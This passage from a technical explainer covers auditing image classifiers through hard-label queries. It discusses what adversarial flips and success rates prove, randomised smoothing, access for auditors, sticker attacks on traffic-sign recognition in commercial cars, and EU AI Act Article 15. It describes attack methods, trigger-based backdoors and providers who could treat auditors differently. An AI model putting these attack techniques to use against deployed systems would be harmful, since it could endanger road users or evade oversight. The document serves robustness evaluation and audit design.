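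The auditor can test for that with a picture whose label has to change. She blends a photograph of a cat into one of a bus in ten steps. If the service labeled the bus photograph "bus" before the audit but returns "tiger cat" for it at the last step, it has stopped classifying her pictures normally. She can also recheck flips she has already confirmed. If they all disappear at once, the provider has either updated the model or changed how it treats her account.

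The access agreement should require the provider to give the auditor the same model, preprocessing and threshold that customers get, and to disclose any security filter that acts on her queries. If the filter is part of the normal service, she can report results with and without it. The provider should also keep its own log, with the model version for each query, so that the two sides can compare records.

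The provider supplies these records, so the auditor also needs independent evidence. The audit agreement can allow an independent customer to resubmit a random sample of the auditor's pictures through the ordinary service. If the provider answers the auditor differently from other customers on 5% of her pictures, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the service's answers to the same picture vary at random, the customer also has to repeat each query to tell special treatment from chance.

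The provider can also record a cryptographic hash of the model file before the audit. A hash is a short code that is practically certain to change if anyone alters the file. Comparing it with a second hash taken after the audit shows whether the file has changed, but not whether the service was running that file. To confirm that, an inspector would have to examine the deployment itself.

### What the log must hold

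To repeat the audit, other people need more than the final pictures and a success rate. The log should contain:

- **The plan.** The query budget, distance measure, stopping rule, acceptable labels and rule for repeated answers, all with the date on which the auditor fixed them.
- **The original photographs.** Their source, their correct labels and the reason for each exclusion.
- **Every file as she sent it.** The exact bytes matter, because two programs can compress the same picture differently.
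- **Every reply in full.** This includes errors, refusals and timeouts, along with the hard label that she derived from each reply.
- **The circumstances of each query.** The time, account, service address, model version and settings, with the exact question if the service takes text.
- **The purpose of each query.** A search step, a repeat, a control and a final check count differently in the results.
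- **The code.** Its version, settings and random seeds, which allow others to generate the same random changes.
- **The checks.** The answers to the control pictures, the people's labels for the altered pictures and the agreement with the provider.

A million uncompressed 224-by-224-pixel images take up about 150 gigabytes. If that is too much, the auditor can keep the originals, the final images and the controls in full, and store a hash of every other file along with the code and replies needed to rebuild it. Anyone who rebuilds a file can then compare hashes to confirm that it matches the one the auditor submitted.

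## What the results prove about robustness

An audit produces a success rate, some flipped images and some images on which every search failed. A flipped image proves that the classifier can fail, but a failed search proves very little, even after a million queries.

### What one flipped image proves

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "tiger cat", and the search finds an altered version at an ℓ2 distance of 3 that gets the label "bus". If the labellers confirm that the altered version still shows a tiger cat, the auditor has proved that this version of the classifier fails within a distance of 3 from this photograph. The proof requires no assumptions about how the network works, and a stronger attack cannot overturn it.

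The figure of 3 is only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The nearest failure might be at a distance of 2.9 or 0.1.

The upper bound can be very loose. Chen ran several attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, allowing each up to 40,000 queries per image. The average ℓ∞ distance at which they reached the boundary was 0.202 for Sign-OPT, 0.060 for HopSkipJump and 0.038 for RayS. An auditor who had used only Sign-OPT, which was designed for ℓ2 distance, would have reported an average distance at least five times too large.

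Flips also set an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation up to a stated size. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that calculating this share exactly is generally intractable. Researchers therefore use attacks to find an upper bound, and stronger attacks give a tighter one.

Suppose the auditor submits 250 unaltered photographs, the classifier gets 200 of them right, and her attack makes it misclassify 60 of those within the size limit. The attack's success rate is 60/200 = 30%, and robust accuracy is at most 140/250 = 56%. The two figures don't add up to 100%, because the 50 photographs that the classifier got wrong from the start also lower robust accuracy.

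Readers can easily confuse these figures in published results. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swin-B network with 75.05% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 47.42% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. AutoAttack therefore caused the network to misclassify about 37% of the photographs it had got right. The network's 53% error rate under attack also includes the photographs it had already got wrong.

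### What a success rate proves

For the 200 photographs in the example, the conclusion is certain: at least 30% of them have an adversarial example within the limit. To say anything about the other photographs that the system receives, the auditor must have drawn her sample at random from them, and she needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for shares, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

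where p is the observed share, n is the number of photographs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 200, it runs from about 24% to 37%.

The interval covers the success rate of this particular search with this budget. Its upper end is not a limit on the share of photographs that have an adversarial example, because the search may have missed any number of them. That share could be 100%, so the auditor can only state a minimum. With z = 1.645, which puts all of the 5% risk on one side, she can say with 95% confidence that at least 25% of the photographs from this source have an adversarial example within the allowed distance.

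Different attacks can have very different success rates on the same model. Chen ran four hard-label attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, with the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and the same maximum of 10,000 queries per image. Opt succeeded on 14.2% of 1,000 images, HopSkipJump on 19.9%, Sign-OPT on 36.0% and RayS on 99.8%. The 95% interval for Opt runs from about 12% to 16.5%. Testing more images would have narrowed this interval without bringing it closer to 99.8%.

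An auditor who runs several attacks should count an image as flipped if any of them flips it. If one attack flips 60 of the 200 photographs and another flips 50, with 20 in common, she has flipped 90, a success rate of 45%. AutoAttack combines results the same way. Mao and colleagues describe it as three gradient-based attacks and one, Square, that uses only the classifier's output scores, with the worst result counting for each image.

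### Why a failed search proves little

Suppose the auditor submits a million altered versions of a cat photograph, and the classifier labels them all "tiger cat". A second classifier could agree with the first on every image except one, which she did not submit and which it labels "bus". Both classifiers would give her the same million answers, so she cannot tell from her log which one she tested.

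Choosing the queries more cleverly doesn't help. A good search uses each returned label to choose the next query, but both classifiers return the same labels, so the search would submit the same queries to either one.

She can't submit every image either. If each of the 150,528 values may move up or down by as many as 4 steps out of 255, it can take nine levels. That allows 9¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

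People can build a classifier much like the second one by deliberately training a failure, called a backdoor, into a network. The network works normally unless a picture contains a particular pattern, such as a small yellow square in one corner, in which case it gives a label the attacker chose. An auditor who never submits a picture with that pattern sees only normal answers. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box tests don't detect reliably.

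They also state the general rule that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The right assumption can help a lot. In the two-number example from earlier, an auditor who knows that the boundary is a straight line needs only two points on it, such as (3.33, 0) and (0, 2.5), to calculate that the shortest distance is 2. Lowd and Meek's guarantee for spam filters likewise depended on the filter being linear.

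A weaker assumption is that failures always fill a region of some minimum size. Suppose the classifier takes two numbers between 0 and 1, and every failure region contains a disc of radius 0.1. A grid of 64 queries is then certain to hit every failure region. With ten inputs, the same method takes 16¹⁰ queries, or about a trillion. With 150,528 inputs, it is infeasible.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) formally connects certifying a black-box classifier with what an adversary can do with a limited number of queries.

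A failed search still provides some evidence of robustness, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds an adversarial example when one exists. Suppose half of all photographs have an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. If the search finds 90% of those, a failure lowers the chance that the photograph has one from 50% to 9%. If it finds 10% of them, a failure lowers the chance only to 47%.

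### How many failures hard-label searches miss

Researchers can estimate what a hard-label search misses by testing it on public networks, where they can also run attacks that use gradients. Djilani and colleagues did this with 5,000 ImageNet photographs and classifiers trained to resist attacks. Their hard-label attack, SignFlip, shrinks a perturbation step by step and flips the signs of a few randomly chosen entries. The table gives success rates for perturbations within an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

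| Attack | Access | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | weights and gradients | 50.53% | 43.84% | 25.95% | 25.98% |
| Square | scores, 1,000 queries | 20.58% | 16.05% | 8.56% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | hard labels, 1,000 queries | 4.60% | 4.29% | 1.42% | 1.65% |

On ResNet-50, SignFlip failed on 95.71% of the photographs. AutoAttack's success rate was 39.55 percentage points higher than SignFlip's, so if both rates refer to the same photographs, at least 39.55/95.71 = 41% of SignFlip's failures had an adversarial example within the limit. On Swin-L, at least 25% did. An auditor with only hard labels could not have known that these adversarial examples existed.

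SignFlip's success rates can also rank classifiers' robustness in the wrong order. SignFlip succeeded less often on Swin-B (1.28%) than on the larger Swin-L (1.65%), but AutoAttack succeeded more often on Swin-B (27.14%) than on Swin-L.

The gap is much smaller in easier settings. On an undefended ResNet-50, RayS flipped 99.8% of the images, while an attack with gradients flipped all of them. Chen also tested RayS on the defended CIFAR-10 classifier, at a limit of 0.031. RayS lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0%, while 100 steps of PGD, a standard gradient attack, lowered it to 50.6%. RayS therefore found about nine failures for every ten that PGD found.

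Several differences could explain why SignFlip did so much worse. Chen's pictures had 3,072 values instead of about 150,000, the limit was roughly twice as large, and each search could use 40 times as many queries. SignFlip might have done better with 40,000 queries, but Djilani and colleagues don't report that test.

Bigger budgets were also tested for two other attacks, TREMBA and BASES, which combine helper networks with feedback from the target. Quadrupling TREMBA's budget raised its success rate on the defended ResNet-50 only from 3.56% to 5.24%. BASES did no better with a quadrupled budget, but that test is less informative because the extra budget went into calculations on the helper networks, not into more queries to the target.

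Choosing a better helper network made more difference. GHOST makes adversarial examples on a helper network, which it varies slightly at random so that the examples don't depend on the quirks of one network. It relies on these examples also fooling the audited classifier, so the auditor needs to submit only one picture per photograph. Against Swin-L, GHOST succeeded on 0.53% of photographs with an ordinary helper and on 8.16% with a helper trained to resist attacks. With the second helper, one query per photograph found about five times as many failures as SignFlip found with 1,000.

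The defended helper works less well than the ordinary one against an undefended target. On the ordinary ResNet-50, GHOST's success rate was 17.95% with the defended helper and 49.36% with the ordinary one. An auditor who doesn't know how the provider trained its classifier should try both, which takes two queries per photograph.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that training against strong gradient attacks also protects a classifier from black-box attacks. That seems right for an outsider with 1,000 queries. However, the same figures show that a low success rate for black-box attacks doesn't mean the classifier has few adversarial examples. A more determined attacker, or one who obtains the weights, might find examples that these attacks missed.

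AutoAttack doesn't find every failure either, so it also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and shortened the others to save computing time. Its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The shorter evaluation did not harm comparisons between networks tested in the same way, but it counted some fragile images as robust.

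### When gradients mislead

Hard-label searches sometimes find failures that gradient attacks miss. The classic example is defensive distillation, a defence from 2016 that Brendel and colleagues tested in their 2018 paper. It changes the last step of the network, which turns a score xᵢ for each category into a probability:

e^(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ/T).

A high temperature, T, makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The developer deploys the second network at T = 1.

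Suppose T was 100 in training, and the second network gives a picture a score of 300 for "cat" and 0 for "bus". At T = 100, the probability of "cat" is about 0.95. At T = 1, the probability of "bus" is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Small changes to the picture leave it at zero, so the gradient is also zero, and an attack that relies on the gradient has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking.

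Dividing all the scores by the same number T never changes which one is largest, so the network gives the same hard labels at T = 100 as at T = 1. The decision boundary is therefore in the same place, and a search that uses only labels isn't affected. The success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but this doesn't show that the network became more robust.

Brendel and colleagues confirmed this with the Boundary Attack. Although they describe the perturbations as fairly similar in size, the typical ℓ2 distance for the distilled network was only 8% larger than for an ordinary one on handwritten digits but 52% larger on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have helped slightly on CIFAR-10, or the search may have worked less well, but the network was far from robust either way.

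The first gradient attacks on this defence failed because they calculated gradients from the probabilities. Other researchers restored the success rate to almost 100% by calculating them from the scores instead.

Something similar seems to have happened with three later defences in Chen's tests. One of them, adversarial interpolation training, kept 75.3% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, but only 46.9% under RayS. The Square attack, which uses scores but not gradients, reduced its accuracy to 69.0%, so masked gradients can't be the whole explanation.

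Chen blames the loss, the number that an attack tries to increase. PGD used cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose one altered picture of a cat gets 0.40 for "cat" and 0.39 for "bus", while another gets 0.40 for "cat" and no more than 0.05 for any other label. Both have the same cross-entropy, although only the first is close to being misclassified. RayS avoids this problem because it compares distances to the boundary.

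The choice of attack also reversed the ranking of the defences. Under PGD, adversarial interpolation training was 19 percentage points ahead of an older defence called TRADES. Under RayS, it was about 10 points behind. The RayS result doesn't prove that TRADES is more robust, because its best result, 55.3% under a different gradient attack, is also only an upper bound.

Chen didn't compare RayS with AutoAttack, which combines attacks with different losses and is therefore less likely to give misleading results. The results show that an auditor with full access should run a hard-label search as well as gradient-based attacks, but not that hard labels are a good substitute for gradients.

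### What a random sample proves

An auditor who wants an upper limit on the failure rate has to measure instead how often the classifier fails on images drawn at random by a stated procedure. Suppose she draws 300 images independently and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

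If an auditor draws n images at random and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws. The auditor has to fix the number of draws and the sampling method beforehand. The formula no longer applies if she adjusts later images in response to the classifier's earlier answers.

The limit holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. If she drew 300 photographs from last month's uploads, it applies to similar uploads. If she made 300 copies of one photograph, each with random noise added, it applies to that photograph with that kind of noise. Neither test rules out an adversarial example.

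A photograph can pass every random test anyone could run and still have an adversarial example nearby. Suppose the image has 150,528 values and the classifier's decision boundary is flat and a distance of 1 away. A deliberate change slightly longer than 1 can cross the boundary. A random change of length 10 crosses it only if the cosine of the angle between the change and the boundary's normal is at least 0.1. The typical cosine is about 0.0026, and the chance of reaching 0.1 is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

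*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes statistical verification methods, which estimate the probability that a random input from a chosen region violates the robustness condition. Some of these methods, including PROVERO and RoMA, sample inputs and need only black-box access, while others sample values in the network's intermediate layers and need access to its internals.

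*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduced PROVERO, which measures robustness without relying on any attack. Its advantage is that two auditors who sample the same region should get similar results, whereas two attacks can give results as different as 14% and 99.8%. But the word "verification" can mislead readers, because a region can pass such a test at a very strict threshold and still contain adversarial examples.

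The number of draws needed depends on what the auditor wants to show. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more takes 300 draws if none of them fails. Estimating an unknown rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,400 draws under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any rate.

Testing many photographs requires still more queries. If an auditor makes 300 noisy copies of each of 200 photographs, limits that each hold with 95% confidence could be wrong for about ten photographs. To be 95% confident that all 200 limits hold, she can allow each one a 0.025% chance of error instead of 5%. This takes 826 clean draws per photograph, or about 165,000 queries in total.

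### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to guarantee robustness against every small perturbation, and it needs only hard labels. The guarantee applies to a new classifier built from the original one. To label a picture, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label.

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. If the original classifier gives the top label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, the smoothed classifier can't change its answer within an ℓ2 distance of

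R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the noisy copies "cat", the share falls fastest as the picture moves if the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After a move of length r, the share is therefore at least Φ(1.28 − r/σ). With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.2, this is Φ(0.48), or about 68%, so "cat" still wins. At r = 0.32, the share could fall to one half.

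Smoothing gives a guarantee because it replaces the classifier's answer for a single image with a vote over many noisy copies. The original classifier may label one isolated, unqueried image "bus", but the chance that random noise produces exactly that image is practically zero, so the vote doesn't change.

The auditor can't submit all possible noisy copies, so she has to estimate p from a sample. If the classifier labels 920 of 1,000 copies "cat", the lower 95% confidence limit for p is just above 0.90, and she can certify a radius of 0.32 with that confidence. If it labels all 1,000 "cat", she can certify a radius of about 0.69. Getting the same label on all of 10,000 copies would raise this only to 0.86.

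These radii are small for a photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, a distance of 0.32 changes each one by about a fifth of a step out of 255. The noise typically changes each value by about 64 steps. A classifier not trained on noisy pictures may label so few of the copies correctly that the auditor can't certify anything.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the one customers use. The deployed classifier might classify the original photograph as a cat and a picture 0.01 away as a bus, even though the smoothed classifier has a valid certificate for a distance of 0.32. To give customers the guarantee, the provider would have to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network perhaps 1,000 times for each upload.

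The auditor learns that, for any picture within 0.2 of the photograph, the deployed classifier labels at least 68% of that picture's noisy copies "cat". This result applies only to heavily noisy pictures, which the service may never receive. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so the label may be wrong.

### Whether auditors need more than black-box access

An auditor who has the classifier's weights can sometimes prove that no adversarial example exists within a given limit, which no number of queries could prove. In the two-number example, the classifier outputs "cat" when 3x + 4y is below 10. If both numbers must stay within 1 of zero, 3x + 4y can't exceed 3 + 4 = 7, so the classifier outputs "cat" for every input within that limit.

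For a real network, the verifier has to show that the correct label's score stays above every other score throughout the allowed region. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Verifiers therefore either use approximate bounds, which can fail to certify a robust image, or need much more computation.

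Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. One of their main reasons is that finitely many queries can't prove anything. They also argue that gradient attacks find more failures with less effort, and that many black-box attacks only estimate, slowly and imprecisely, the gradient that white-box access would supply directly. HopSkipJump is one of these attacks.

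They also argue that black-box explanations often fail to identify which features caused a decision, whereas an auditor who can look inside the network may find an internal representation of a misleading feature and can help the developer fix it. They propose attacking a network's internal values instead of the input pixels. Several studies of vision models suggest that networks that resist such attacks also resist attacks on the input.

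In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that methods such as input/output auditing would always verify a system's performance better than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur argue more carefully for black-box access, which they ask for only as a minimum. They value it partly because an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly and because stronger access brings extra risks. They also say the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

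Querying a live service can't guarantee that its classifier is robust for customers, because the provider can treat an auditor differently, and a correct label for one image doesn't show that nearby images are also labelled correctly. But a label change found through the live service does cover the whole pipeline, which a gradient attack on a copy of the network may not.

For image classifiers, the AutoAttack results support Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access, because they show that a hard-label search can miss most of a defended classifier's failures. The distillation and RayS results qualify that case, because they show that an auditor who relies only on gradients can also be badly wrong.

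Not all of the case for inside access applies to image classifiers. Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, or further training, to reveal dangerous abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. This mainly concerns language models, which can produce harmful text after a little retraining. A classifier with a fixed list of categories has no comparable hidden ability for a user to unlock, although it can have a backdoor. The argument about causes applies only in part, because an auditor can often test a suspected cue by editing it and counting how often the label changes. Inside access would help most when the auditor doesn't know which cue to suspect.

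Providers worry that white-box access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on site in a secure room, as nuclear inspectors do, or giving them "de facto white-box access", in which their programs run on the provider's servers and the weights never leave. For an image classifier, the auditor could send the provider a gradient attack, receive only the altered pictures and submit them to the live service herself. Each picture takes one query to test, and any that flips the service's decision is a confirmed failure once the labellers have checked it.

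## What the results say about safety and legal duties

A confirmed flip proves that the classifier made an error, but most errors harm nobody. Whether an error causes harm depends on how often the image that triggers it occurs, whether a person or the rest of the system catches it, and what happens if they don't.

### From a wrong label to harm

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard from two European standards bodies, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An attack success rate is only one factor in that probability. For a car that reads stop signs, the number of signs that both the car and the driver miss is

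n × c × e × u,

where n is the number of times a car approaches a stop sign, c is the share of approaches with the condition that triggers the error, e is the share of those on which the car misses the sign, and u is the share of missed signs that the driver overlooks too.

Suppose n is 10 million. On one approach in a million, the sign has an adversarial sticker that hides it from the car 90% of the time. On one in 20, the sun is low, and the car misses the sign 1% of the time. Drivers overlook 5% of the signs that the car misses.

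| Condition | Approaches affected | Missed by the car | Missed by the driver too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 10 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Low sun | 500,000 | 5,000 | 250 |

The figures are invented, but they show why an adversarial success rate isn't an accident rate. The sticker is 90 times as likely as low sun to fool the car, yet low sun accounts for over 500 times as many missed signs. The factors also affect each other. Low sun dazzles drivers as well as cameras, and if drivers then overlook 20% of the signs instead of 5%, the last figure rises from 250 to 1,000. Even then, most of the missed signs will be at empty junctions, where missing a sign doesn't cause an accident.

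For deliberate attacks, past frequency is a poor guide to c. If someone publishes a working sticker design, others can copy it within days and choose the busiest junctions. But anyone who wants to cause a crash can also cover or remove a stop sign, which works on every car and most drivers. The auditor therefore has to ask who would gain from the error and whether they have an easier way to cause it.

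### Stop signs and four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well published attacks work on complete cars. An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had reported consistently fooling a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from popular US brands. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, for a total of five pairs of car and sign.

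The researchers reproduced three attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, that put stickers on a sign to hide it from the car. They couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public object detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They didn't run a hard-label search on the cars. Five pairs, three attacks and two detectors make 30 combinations, and they drove each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

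Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, both on all three drives. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. Both successes were against stop sign recognition on the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed limit recognition. FTE, the attack with the best published transfer rate, didn't work on any car.

Part of the explanation may be that a car has many chances to detect a sign as it approaches. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

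Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula. If the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds on stretch j with probability fⱼ, then

hiding rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

If the probability of success is 50% on each of five stretches, a hiding attack succeeds overall 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9%. Averaging over all the camera frames would give 50% for both. The last two columns of the table give the researchers' results for stop signs when the attacker has full access to the detector.

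| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the four cars | Average over frames | Hiding rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The formula assumes that success on one stretch is independent of success on the next, which is doubtful because the sticker, light and camera stay the same for the whole approach. If the attack works on either every stretch or none, the hiding rate in the five-stretch example is 50%, not 3.1%. The results on the cars were all or nothing, with either three successes in three drives or none.

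Memory also doesn't explain which car the stickers fooled. That car had this kind of memory, and the only car without it resisted all six attacks on it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, which is about as much as their results support. The cars' detectors may have differed too much from the public ones.

The 6.67% could be too low for ordinary roads. The tests took place in a rooftop car park at 5 mph, the speed limit there. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. With a 90% success rate per second, the formula gives a hiding rate of 24% at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph.

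Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is too strong because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four of those brands. A brand's other models may use different software.

The study measured what the car displayed, so none of these figures is an accident rate. A driver who sees a stop sign with a few stickers on it will usually still stop. The risk is greater in a car that acts on the sign without the driver, particularly with fake signs, which could make it brake for no reason.

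### When a single label decides

An upload filter checks each picture only once, often with no person to catch its mistakes. If it returns "accept", the picture is public. The uploader also has a motive to evade the filter and can try again, so one success is enough, as in the appearing attack. A filter that wrongly accepts 5% of altered pictures, independently each time, has a 79% probability of accepting at least one in 30 attempts. In a January 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial labelling services and needed only about 20 queries per success. Those services don't screen for banned content, but the result suggests that a persistent uploader wouldn't need many attempts. For upload filters, the success rate within a realistic number of attempts is therefore close to the figure that matters.

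A phone app that checks moles for melanoma also acts on one label, but hardly anyone would alter a photograph to hide their own cancer. Suppose 100,000 people use the app, 500 of them have a melanoma, and the app wrongly reassures 50 of those by calling their melanomas benign. All 50 remain undiagnosed if the app is the only check, but only ten do if a dermatologist also looks at every photograph and catches 80% of the app's misses. An attack that can flip the label on 90% of photographs doesn't change either number if nobody uses it.

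An audit of the app is useful mainly for finding the cues that affect its scores. For example, a pigmentation setting raised melanoma scores in Rahman and colleagues' 2026 tests. That result gives the auditor a reason to collect photographs of pale melanomas and count how many the app misses, though it doesn't prove that classifiers miss them.

### Cameras, weather and patients

A classifier that resists every adversarial search can still fail when the camera changes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, separates adversarial changes to the input from natural ones. Natural changes often come from a distribution shift, where the pictures in use differ systematically from those in the training or test data, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner.

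A hard-label audit is particularly uninformative about natural errors because its search starts only from photographs that the classifier gets right. The attack success rate therefore leaves out the errors that people meet in ordinary use. An app that misses 40% of melanomas in dark skin could have a very low attack success rate on the remaining 60%.

Average accuracy can hide the same problem. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of pictures from one group of patients and 70% from another, and the second group makes up a tenth of the test set. Its overall accuracy on the test set is 92.5%. In a clinic where the groups are equal in size, the same classifier would be right only 82.5% of the time.

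Even good results on real objects apply only to the conditions of the test. In Wang and colleagues' study, all four cars recognised the unaltered signs on every drive, but the team drove only on sunny afternoons with no traffic, so the results don't show how the cars perform in rain, at night or with a dirty lens. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026), a draft standard on evaluating computer vision, similarly warns that its metrics measure performance at one point in time and under defined conditions, and don't by themselves guarantee stable performance elsewhere.

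To cover ordinary changes in cameras, weather and people, the auditor has to photograph the same kinds of subject under the conditions the system will face, and report the error rate for each condition separately. This test also requires only hard labels.

### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law here, and its robustness duties cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. The text is in the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Three of the paragraphs matter most for an audit:

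- Paragraph 3 obliges providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.
- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It suggests backup plans and other kinds of redundancy.
- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to change a system's outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

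A confirmed adversarial flip is therefore mainly evidence about compliance with paragraph 5. A classifier that fails whenever the background changes has a problem under paragraph 4, even if nobody attacks it. Neither paragraph sets a perturbation size, a maximum attack success rate or a level of access for testers, or requires hard-label tests. Paragraph 2 leaves measurement methods to be developed later, with the Commission's encouragement.

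The duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, which entered into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration.
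- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

These dates hold even if the supporting standards are late. A system on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. An auditor should therefore record when the provider first sold the system and what has changed since.

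Many image classifiers fall outside these duties. An ordinary upload filter, for example, is on neither list. Cars come under EU vehicle-approval law, and the Act exempts them from most of its requirements, including Article 15. The traffic-sign results help explain how an attack can fail in a whole system, but they aren't evidence about compliance with Article 15.

### Standards and guidance

Providers will probably look to harmonised standards for the detail that Article 15 lacks. The European Commission has requested standards on robustness and cybersecurity, among other subjects, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Providers can also comply in other ways.

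The standards are late. Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a Cypriot newspaper report on a European Parliament research note, gives a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. Politis reports that only the quality management standard had been published by October 2026.

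The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has been out for comment since May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Its table of contents includes adversarial testing, with subsections on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. It doesn't list a hard-label test, but an auditor could describe one under these headings. According to the introduction, providers can't eliminate every risk, and the measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks.

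The draft's definition of an adversarial example could cause trouble for auditors who use realistic edits, because it covers only small perturbations and so might exclude a photograph with a new background. The draft defines model evasion more broadly, as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, and that seems to cover such a photograph.

The robustness standard is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a separate part about robustness, 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a robustness guide for providers to use until the standards are ready.

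*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the planned standards are too general. A test should depend on which aspect of performance must stay stable, which changes the system must withstand and where it operates, but the standards don't yet cover these in enough detail. The examples above support this. An upload filter needs to be tested with repeated, deliberate attempts to fool it, while a skin app needs to be tested with photographs taken on many phones and showing many kinds of skin.

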